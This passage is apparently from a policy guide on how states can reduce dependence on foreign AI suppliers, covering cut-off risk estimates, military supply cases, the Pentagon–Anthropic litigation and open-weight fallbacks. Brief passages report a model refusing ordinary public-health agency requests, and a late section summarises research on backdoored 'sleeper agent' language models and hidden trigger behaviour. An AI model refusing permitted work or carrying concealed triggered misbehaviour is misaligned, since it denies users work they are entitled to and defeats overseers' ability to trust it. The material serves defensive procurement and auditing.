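A low estimate is appropriate for an authority that uses an older model with no unusual abilities in cyberattack or biology, in a state that has no dispute with Washington. Government review before release should also lower the estimate. A higher one is appropriate for a service that always adopts the newest model, or for a state in a trade dispute or close to a war. The allied record does not apply to a state already under American sanctions, for which even 22 per cent may be too low.

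The geometric mean of the range's endpoints is about 5.5 per cent, close to the 5 per cent assumed earlier, but officials should not treat it as a measurement. Wide as the range is, it still understates the uncertainty, because one event in four years is statistically compatible with a true rate between one event in about 160 years and more than one a year.

A range can still settle some decisions. In the earlier example, a fallback for the hosted model prevented 12.8 lost days in an 18-day cut-off, worth €2.56 million. Multiplying that by the two probabilities gives about €36,000 and €560,000 a year. A fallback that costs less than €36,000 a year is worth buying at either probability, while one that costs more than €560,000 is not worth buying at either if short cut-offs are the only concern. If the cost falls between these figures, officials have to decide which column better describes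 their state.

Other kinds of cut-off need their own estimates. In none of the cases since 1990 did a government order a stop command sent to an ally's equipment. This is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even if the yearly chance were 8 per cent, 36 years would pass without an event about one time in twenty. Better reasons for a low estimate are that Nvidia documents no such function and would lose customers everywhere by using one. For installed accelerators, an estimate well below 1 per cent seems reasonable.

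The estimated likelihood of being refused replacement chips should be much higher for any country that Washington suspects of being a smuggling route. The November 2026 rule imposed new licence requirements on five countries at once, none of which was an American adversary.

Officials should recalculate the estimates each year. If 2027 passes without another withdrawal, the range for the hosted model moves only slightly, to between 1.3 and 18 per cent. A second withdrawal that year would raise it to between 2.2 and 28 per cent.

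## Checking military systems

A supplier or its government may object to a military operation and withdraw support while the system is in use. Armed forces therefore cannot rely on the assumption behind the probabilities above, that a cut-off is equally likely on any day.

An air force may be much more likely to lose an imported system mid-campaign because the supplier state opposes the campaign than for unrelated reasons. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance each year of fighting a 60-day campaign, and a 5 per cent chance of an unrelated 18-day cut-off. In a year with both, the probability that they overlap is about (60 + 18) ÷ 365, or 21 per cent. The yearly chance of losing the system mid-campaign is then 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.21, or about 0.1 per cent. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the supplier state disapproves of the campaign and withdraws support, that adds 0.10 × 0.20, or 2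 per cent, nearly twenty times as much. Officials should therefore list the campaigns the force might fight and ask whether the supplier and its government would accept each one.

Many military systems run on classified networks with no internet connection, which blocks remote stop commands, as it does for an isolated cluster of accelerators. But staff have to carry in every new model and security patch and get it approved, so the software goes out of date faster than it would in a civilian ministry. In City AM's *UK defence chief*, Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, Britain's most senior officer, warns that forces that don't adopt new models at least every six months will lose future wars. At that pace, a force that froze its models for two years to stay independent would miss at least four rounds of improvement.

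### The F-35 and its support

In March 2025, while the United States had paused help for Ukraine, European politicians and newspapers asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35, a Lockheed Martin fighter that nearly twenty countries fly or have ordered. The Pentagon's F-35 programme office replied that the aircraft has no kill switch. Lockheed Martin said it delivers everything its customers need to sustain the jet. The Swiss defence ministry, which had ordered the aircraft, also denied that anyone could block it remotely.

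All three had an interest in reassuring the public, but nobody has produced evidence of a switch. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, states flatly that none exists. Kellerman also quotes a former American defence official, interviewed by Farrell and Newman for *Wired*, who pointed to maintenance, software updates and intelligence for mapping and targeting. All of these depend on the United States, which can stop them.

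The F-35 uses mission data files to help identify enemy radars and missiles. Specialists prepare these files for each region at laboratories on Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, some of which have British, Australian, Norwegian or Italian staff. Without new files the jet still flies, but its pilot relies on an increasingly outdated picture of the enemy's air defences.

Spare parts for the F-35 come from a global pool that the American government owns and allocates, and even the American fleet has run short. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found that American F-35s were fit for a mission only about 55 per cent of the time, and it blamed repair backlogs and missing parts for much of the shortfall.

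The third dependency is the logistics software that tracks maintenance and orders parts. The same auditors warned in 2016 that its central hub in the United States had no backup, and a failure there could take the whole fleet offline. Programme officials have reportedly said that a unit can operate for about 30 days while disconnected.

Nobody has cut off an F-35 operator in this way, but the Afghan air force lost comparable support in 2021. American contractors maintained its Black Hawk helicopters until leaving the country that summer. Nobody sent a command to disable the helicopters, but the share ready to fly fell from 77 per cent in April and May to 39 per cent in June, according to the American inspector general for Afghanistan. Overuse explains part of the fall, since Afghan crews were flying the helicopters well past their scheduled maintenance.

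The United States stopped supplying parts for Iran's F-14 fighters after the 1979 revolution, but Iranian mechanics kept some of them flying for decades with smuggled parts and parts stripped from other aircraft. Trained mechanics and a stock of parts can therefore keep a fleet working long after its supplier cuts it off, though the fleet shrinks over time.

### Coverage and intelligence in Ukraine

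The best-known story of a supplier intervening during a military operation concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Coverage near the Crimean coast had never been on, and Musk refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it because he feared a wider war. He later added that American sanctions on Crimea barred him from enabling it without government approval. A year after the operation, Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk said that he had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off, but Isaacson corrected this within days of the first extract.

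In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate incident that would count as remote disablement. Citing three people familiar with the command, it said Musk had ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, in areas including part of the Kherson region. It reported that at least a hundred terminals went offline and troops lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The Crimean refusal is much better established, because Musk confirmed it, and it was enough to defeat the attack there. A defence buyer should therefore check where a service is meant to work, as well as whether someone can turn it off.

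The American government itself intervened in March 2025. President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March. Two days later the director of the CIA confirmed that the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence, and on 7 March the satellite company Maxar said that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme for viewing commercial images. The United States lifted the pause on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia.

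Ukrainian officers told *Time* that the pause had weakened their warning of Russian air attacks and led to deaths, especially in Kursk, the Russian region where Ukrainian troops held territory. Russian forces retook Sudzha, the main town there, around when the pause ended, but they had been closing in on its supply road for weeks, so the pause may have hastened a retreat that was already coming. *Forbes* also reported that Washington had stopped updating the radar jammers on Ukraine's F-16 fighters. If so, this was a small-scale version of withholding mission data files.

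Military AI is exposed to the same kind of loss. A targeting model on a ministry's own servers would have kept running that week, but anyone using it with American images would have had no new ones to run it on.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the United States itself feared that a company would cut off its forces' access to AI. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

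In autumn 2025 the department asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept two, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders also said that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. A commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call, and Michael described Anthropic's position as a bid for an "operational veto".

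On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from national security systems. In a supporting memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so. Once a model is on a military system, its weights do not change, and the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users type. It can change the model's behaviour only by training a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before anyone uses it in operations. The government offered no evidence against this. Within a week of warning the court about a shut-off, Michael submitted a second declaration that discussed only the risk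 in updates. The department's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not its "true concern". The argument had shifted from a shut-off switch to the supply of updates, as it had with the F-35.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She held that the law behind this designation concerns covert sabotage by an adversary and does not cover a company that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Part of her evidence was that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which they would be unlikely to do if they really feared sabotage.

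On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a broader 2018 law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and that two of the three judges held that the law requires no bad motive. Anthropic said that it had no back door or kill switch. The two judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that the law requires deception and does not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of its terms.

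The two designations rest on different definitions, so the rulings do not contradict each other, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The rulings do differ on motive, as the appeals court found that the department acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation.

The appeals court majority also noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from a public health agency, though nobody had cut off the agency's access. Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A model running on a military force's own servers could likewise refuse a task in the middle of an operation,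 and disconnecting the network would not help.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by early December, so the second designation still stands.

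*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Claude to other suppliers. Several civilian agencies had dropped Claude within a week of the president's order, but the change took more than six months on classified systems. Other American suppliers were available during that time, and the old model was still running. An importing state that lost a model without warning would not have that overlap.

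A state also should not count on a court to restore access quickly in wartime. Earlier in the case, the appeals court declined to suspend the designation while it heard the arguments. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court was reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

Whatever the motive for the designations, American policy now widely reflects the concern about suppliers. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling agencies to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The government's main sanction is to end the contract, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security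 AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out, but this is a weak remedy for a force that cannot do without the system.

Any importing state could reasonably make the same demand of its own suppliers. It should not assume that the American memorandum protects it, because the approval required is the American government's. If an ally shared a system with American forces, the supplier might need American permission to make changes the ally wanted, and could make changes the ally opposed if the United States permitted them.

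### Britain's reliance on American defence AI

British governments have long accepted this kind of military dependence. A British prime minister can order the launch of Trident nuclear missiles without American consent, but the missiles come from a shared pool that the United States maintains. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry, estimated that if American cooperation ended completely, Britain's nuclear capability would probably last months rather than years. Few published assessments of military AI estimate how long a system would keep working without foreign support.

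The UK's dependence in AI is growing. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes "kill switch" anxieties in Westminster and a worry among some policymakers that the country is tying itself more closely to an untrustworthy ally. The UK's *Defence Investment Plan* allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, adds that secrecy and reliance on private contractors are weakening human control, which would be a problem even if the contractors were British.

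Andy Burnham's government has responded by adding partners while staying close to Washington. On 24 August 2026, Burnham signed an agreement that makes Britain the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military systems on battlefield data. This gives Britain data that it does not have to get from an American company. On 22 September, he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, meant partly to help the two countries' forces work together. The partnership brings military benefits, but forces that share systems also tend to need the same updates at the same time.

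The Ministry of Defence has told critics of its contracts with Palantir, an American maker of data-analysis software, that its data stays under British control. This assurance addresses the risk of disclosure, but not how long the software would run if Palantir or the American government withdrew support.

In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, a September article for the London think tank Chatham House, Tinline (2026) accepts that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology and that relying on it reduces sovereignty. He argues that Britain can nevertheless develop its own AI without giving up either its autonomy or the alliance. This is plausible for individual systems, given enough money and staff, but less so for the whole stack, since British-built models would still run mostly on American chips. A more modest aim would be to decide which operations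 Britain must be able to conduct without American consent, and make the systems for those independent first.

### What a defence buyer should check

A defence ministry should hold the weights, and the keys that decrypt them, on its own computers. Anthropic could not shut down the model it supplied to the Pentagon or a contractor, but other companies' clouds ran that model, and Anthropic's inability doesn't show whether those companies could have shut it down. Open-weight models are attractive to armed forces because some developers will refuse to hand over their weights and the American government could require a licence.

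The contract should also give the ministry the right to modify the model, including by retraining it to do tasks it refuses. If the supplier insists on forbidding certain uses, commanders should compare the list with the campaigns they might have to fight and settle who decides doubtful cases before the contract is signed. Even with a European supplier, a dispute over use would depend on the contract because, as Constantin notes, the EU's AI Act does not cover purely military systems.

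A ministry that takes over this control also takes on the supplier's responsibility for errors. Anthropic may well be right that its models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Cole and Wilkinson, who want mandatory testing, cite an American strike on a school in Iran that allegedly relied on outdated data. An AI system reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the mistake.

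Freezing a version protects a force from unwanted changes but risks leaving it behind, as the appeals court and Knighton both point out. The ministry can keep the approved version in service while it tests a newer one, and keep the old one ready in case the new one performs poorly. It needs the right to keep running an approved version after the contract ends. It also needs to test quickly, because if approval takes eight months and new models appear every six, each one will be out of date before it enters service.

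Those tests should use the ministry's own data, which the supplier never sees and so cannot train on. If a model wrongly refuses or mishandles a fraction f of relevant requests, the chance that n independent, representative tests reveal at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The ministry needs 299 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that affects one request in a hundred, and 2,995 tests for a fault that affects one in a thousand. Even 2,995 tests would not reliably expose a model that someone had trained to misbehave only on a secret signal. The Pentagon's fear of a "poisoned" update was therefore reasonable in principle, although its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

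Finally, the ministry needs national staff who can run all this without the supplier. It can check this by running the disconnection test described earlier with contractors absent and foreign satellite links, imagery and intelligence cut off. If a targeting system becomes useless after three days without fresh images, its survival time is three days, even if the model could run for years.

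## Preparing a fallback with open-weight models

A supplier can end a hosted service, but neither the supplier nor its government can take back weights that a state has already copied to its own disks. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore call open-weight models a hedge that no producer government can switch off. A state can use this hedge only if it has the weights, enough accelerators to run them and some practice doing so before it is cut off.

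### What a state can still lose

A downloaded model does not update itself. If the developer stops releasing new versions, the state is left with an ageing model and has to deal with weaknesses discovered later, such as new ways to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, on its own. Volunteers and companies maintain most of the software that runs open models, but the accelerators still need drivers and replacements from abroad.

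Licences legally limit how open-weight models can be used. The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases its newest large model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, under its own licence (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes, in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A user who already has a model can keep running it when the terms for later versions change, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Officials should save the licence text with the weights and have a lawyer check whether the developer can terminate the licence.

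A state that delays downloading open weights may also find that they are no longer available. In July 2026, after reports that the American government might restrict Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to the government to defend access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint statement supporting open models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that such restrictions could leave a state's hosted model and its fallback subject to the same jurisdiction. They advise keeping lawfully obtained weights instead of relying on a download site. The Chinese developer Moonshot, for example, publishes its models on Hugging Face, which is an American company.

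### How far open models trail closed ones

By late 2026 the gap on general tests had almost closed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 55, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Anthropic and OpenAI offered newer versions of Fable and Astra by December, so the order may have changed.

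The developer's own results are similar. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scores 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Maier (2026) cautions in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check these figures when the launch post appeared. Now that the weights are available, a ministry can run its own tests.

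Other open models are weaker on these measures but may be good enough. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro ranks above DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index. The best evidence for Alibaba's Qwen models is how companies use them. Airbnb told congressional investigators that one customised Qwen model powers its assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

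A state that wants to avoid Chinese weights has fewer strong options. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests. The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026).

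The gap was much wider in the July 2026 cyber tests of Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best earlier open model | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
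| Writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | 32 per cent | 24 per cent | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network | 1 in 10 attempts | – | 6 or 7 in 10 for the two best |

The simulated network had about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to get through it. It had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-defended ministry. The testers ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from the exploit test alone, which leaves a wide margin of error.

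They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers get the safeguarded versions, so they would lose less by switching to K3 than the table suggests. The assessment covers only cyber skills and doesn't measure how well K3 answers taxpayers' questions.

The gap in cyber capability then narrowed quickly. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the maker of GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. Moonshot, by contrast, deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it, according to Maier. A cyber-defence team may therefore want a different fallback from the one that suits a tax office.

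### How much hardware a fallback needs

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up

2.8 × 10¹² × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 GB

The download page labels the model as 8-bit, which could mean up to twice that size, so staff should add up the file sizes before buying hardware.

The weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 GB and a B200 about 180 GB, and a server usually holds eight. A B200 server therefore has about 1,440 GB, which is nominally just enough for the weights. But the software also needs working memory, so it is safer to assume that only about 90 per cent of the total is available for them.

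Users need memory as well. While a model works on a request, it keeps data on every token (a word or piece of a word) that it has read or written. The number of accelerators is therefore

n = (P × b ÷ 8 + U × L × k) ÷ 0.9m, rounded up

Here P is the number of parameters, b the bits per parameter, U the number of simultaneous requests, L the tokens in each request, k the memory per token and m the memory of one accelerator. The example below assumes k is 70 kilobytes, about what the published design of Moonshot's older K2 model implies. The value may differ for K3.1 Pro, so staff should measure it.

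Suppose 400 requests are in progress at the busiest moment, each with 20,000 tokens, or about 30 pages. Each request needs 1.4 GB of memory, so together they need 560 GB. A request that fills the model's million-token limit needs 70 GB, so ten of those add another 700 GB.

| Load | Memory (GB) | B200s | B200 servers | H100s | H100 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 1,400 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
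| With 400 ordinary requests | 1,960 | 13 | 2 | 28 | 4 |
| With 10 very long requests as well | 2,660 | 17 | 3 | 37 | 5 |
| With one spare server | 2,660 | 17 | 4 | 37 | 6 |

If the ministry allowed nine very long requests at once instead of ten, the load would just fit on 16 B200s, and the ministry would need only two servers instead of three.

The weights are spread across all the working servers, so if one fails, the model stops. If staff have a spare server, they can reload the weights and restart the model. A second complete set of servers would avoid the interruption but double the cost. A cluster with enough memory to hold the model may still be too slow. If each of the 400 users expects 20 tokens a second, the cluster has to produce 8,000 a second, and staff need to run a load test to find out whether it can.

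If a B200 server costs €450,000 and lasts four years, four of them cost €450,000 a year before electricity and staff. The tax authority's fallback for its hosted model was worth between €36,000 and €560,000 a year, so a cluster of this size is hard to justify for that service alone. Several ministries could share it, but after a cut-off they would all need it on the same day. They would have to size it for their combined demand or agree in advance whose requests come first.

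A smaller model is often the better fallback. At 4 bits per parameter, Mistral Large 4 needs 500 GB and fits in one server of eight H100s, with about 76 GB left for requests. A model with 100 billion parameters needs 50 GB and fits on a single H100. Many questions to a tax office are about deadlines and forms, which a model of that size may handle well.

### Building the fallback and rehearsing it

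Officials should use the inventory to find the services that would stop if the hosted model did, and start with those that cannot wait. Staff can draft speeches without the model for 18 days, but a backlog of taxpayers' questions during filing season does real harm.

Staff then download everything the model needs, which means the weights, configuration files, serving software, drivers and licence, and keep copies at two sites, one of them offline. Downloading 1,400 GB takes a little more than three hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Staff record a checksum for each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the developer's checksum if there is one. A match shows that the copy is intact, but not that the original was harmless.

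The weights of K3.1 Pro come in a format that holds only data, so they cannot carry a hidden program. But Moonshot instructs users to run custom code from the download site as well. That code runs with the server's permissions, so staff should review it, save a copy, and run only that copy.

Adapting the service to a new model can take the longest. The American delivery company DoorDash told the House committees that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, although it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. A ministry can reduce this delay by sending all requests through one internal gateway, so that no application calls a supplier directly. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, which makes the connection easy to change. Staff still have to rewrite prompts tuned for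 the old model and check that the new one uses tools such as the taxpayer database correctly.

The ministry should compare the two models on its own past cases, using exactly the compressed version it has stored, because storing weights at fewer bits can lower quality. Suppose the tax authority puts 500 old enquiries with known answers to both models. Only the hosted model gets 40 of them right, and only the fallback gets another 20 right. On the rest, both are right or both are wrong. The fallback is then worse by

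(40 − 20) ÷ 500 = 4 percentage points

The standard error is √(40 + 20 − 20² ÷ 500) ÷ 500, or about 1.5 points, which gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 7 points for the loss. The fallback passes if the authority can accept a loss of 8 points, but if it can accept only 5, the authority needs more test cases or better prompts.

A fallback that nobody uses will decay, as databases change and the people who set it up leave. The authority could send 5 per cent of real enquiries to it every day and have staff check a sample of the answers. It could also send all enquiries to the fallback for one full day each quarter. The daily share reveals broken connections and outdated prompts. The full day is needed to test capacity, because a cluster that copes with 20 users may fail with 400.

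The rule for switching should be written down so that a duty officer can apply it at night without a meeting. For example, the service could switch when ten one-minute probes fail in a row, or as soon as the supplier announces an order. It should return to the hosted model only after that model has passed the ministry's tests again, because Fable 5 came back in July with different filters.

The earlier example assumed that the fallback took two days to start and did 80 per cent of the work, so an 18-day cut-off would lose 5.2 days of work. Starting the fallback at once would reduce the loss to 3.6 days, as would keeping the two-day start but raising its share of the work to 90 per cent. An authority that has a good fallback model but has not tested switching to it should therefore spend its next month rehearsing the switch.

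### Behaviour planted in training

A developer could train a model to behave well until it sees a particular phrase or date. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A state therefore shouldn't assume that adapting imported weights to its own language and data will remove such hidden behaviour.

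Access to the weights helps inspectors. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) measured activity inside models that Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave, and could tell with high accuracy when the models were about to do so. Misbehaviour planted by someone trying to evade inspection might be harder to detect. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) asked four teams to find out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it questions, failed. A state that downloads an open-weight model usually gets the weights without the training data, so it has more to work with than the fourth team but less than the other three.

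Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing from outside will reveal.

Harmful behaviour can also arise unintentionally. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 per cent of its baseline tests. The share rose to 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was intentional, and suggested that it might be a side effect of political training.

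Since inspection can't settle the matter, a ministry should limit the harm a bad answer can do. Running the model without an internet connection prevents it from sending data out. A human, or a model from another developer, can review any code it writes before it is used. Staff can correct a wrong answer about a filing deadline, but a hidden flaw in the tax authority's payment software could stay there for years.

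### Political slant

This problem is easier to test for, and there is good evidence of it. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites studies in which Chinese models avoided questions about Tiananmen and Taiwan or answered them in Beijing's terms, and gave distorted accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also cites a study of a Ugandan chatbot whose makers had adapted Alibaba's Qwen-3 to local languages. The chatbot still repeated Beijing's preferred narratives, and it also softened criticism of Uganda's government.

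A ministry can test models for political slant by adapting a method from CAISI (2025), which asked models a fixed set of questions and measured the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that their answers supported. Its test should cover the country's own border disputes, elections and minorities, in every language the service uses, and should include American and European models. A slant on Taiwan could do real damage in a school tutor or a foreign ministry's briefing tool, but it hardly matters in a system that sorts incoming letters.

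### If Beijing stops the releases

China has begun to regulate exports of AI models but has so far left exceptions for open ones. In July 2026 the authorities discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) limits on overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Their announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), exempts technology that is already open source. It also requires exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies while the ministries finish the list.

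Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including K3.1 Pro, but would grant automatic licences to future open releases. An account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already obtained permission for open releases, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). Foreigners could also keep using restricted models over a network, but the ministry told Xinhua that installing one abroad would count as an export. A foreign government might therefore need Beijing's approval to have a Chinese company install a restricted model, even though it could freely download an openly released one.

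Automatic licences make it easy for Beijing to change its policy, because officials could start refusing them without asking any developer to withdraw a model. Developers may also decide for commercial reasons to stop releasing open weights. CAISI (2026) puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its July 2026 market value at $65 billion. Investors who pay that much will presumably expect the company to charge for more of what it now gives away.

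### The House chairs' warning

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, warned that the United States was becoming dependent on Chinese models as it once had on Huawei's network equipment. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment. The chairs argue that models are harder to trace, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. The company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only when an outside developer identified the Moonshot model. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure, and to give buyers a list of the models inside each product.

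Companies adopt these models anyway, mainly because they are cheap and work well. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang called a Moonshot model "better quality" at a "cheaper cost". Startmag adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have moved several business services from fixed subscriptions to charging by use, which raised many customers' bills. It also cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Since February, Chinese models have handled more than 30 per cent of the weekly traffic from OpenRouter's American corporate customers, up from an average of 11 per cent over the previous year. The share across all American companies is probably lower, because OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy.

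Open-weight models also appeal to companies that want control. In Yicai Global's *China’s Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*, an executive describes running Qwen and Kimi on the company's own servers and training them further on 15 years of sales data. Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid any Chinese developer and have no contract with one.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Unlike a telephone mast, which needs its maker's spare parts and software, a stored model needs nothing from Moonshot. DoorDash's estimates suggest that removal is slow mainly when engineers have built a model deep into a larger system. The chairs also describe some dangers that refusing to use the models wouldn't prevent, such as the reported breach of several South Korean banks this autumn with an attack tool running on a DeepSeek model.

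If Washington adopts the chairs' proposals, a software company that serves both the American government and a foreign ministry may drop Chinese models from its products altogether. A ministry that relies on Chinese weights should also store a model from another country, such as Mistral Large 4 or Ergo, and put it through the same tests. The second model fits on a few disks and can run on the same servers.

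## Deciding how much to build at home

Stored weights give a ministry a working model for as long as it has accelerators to run it, but not a newer model, more accelerators or engineers who could train a replacement. Governments that want those things usually speak of sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some or all of the models, computing power and data on which its AI depends. A state can decide separately for each layer whether to build it at home or import it, and the most expensive layer costs about ten thousand times as much as the cheapest.

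### What each layer costs

| What the state builds | Rough cost | Time | Foreign dependence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference on its own servers | €1.8 million for four B200 servers | Months | Chips, firmware, new weights |
| An adapted open-weight model | €100,000 to a few million | Months | Chips, later versions of the base model |
| A model trained from scratch | €5–27 million in computing, plus staff | One to two years | Chips and their software |
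| A large data centre | About €50,000 per accelerator | Two to three years | Chips, spare parts, sometimes the operator |
| An advanced chip factory | About €19 billion | Five years or more | Lithography machines, memory, materials |

These are orders of magnitude, and the figure for adapting a model is only a guess. The upper training figure comes from Apertus, a Swiss public model. Its developers estimated that the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia accelerators, which is

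4,096 × 90 × 24 ≈ 8.8 million accelerator-hours

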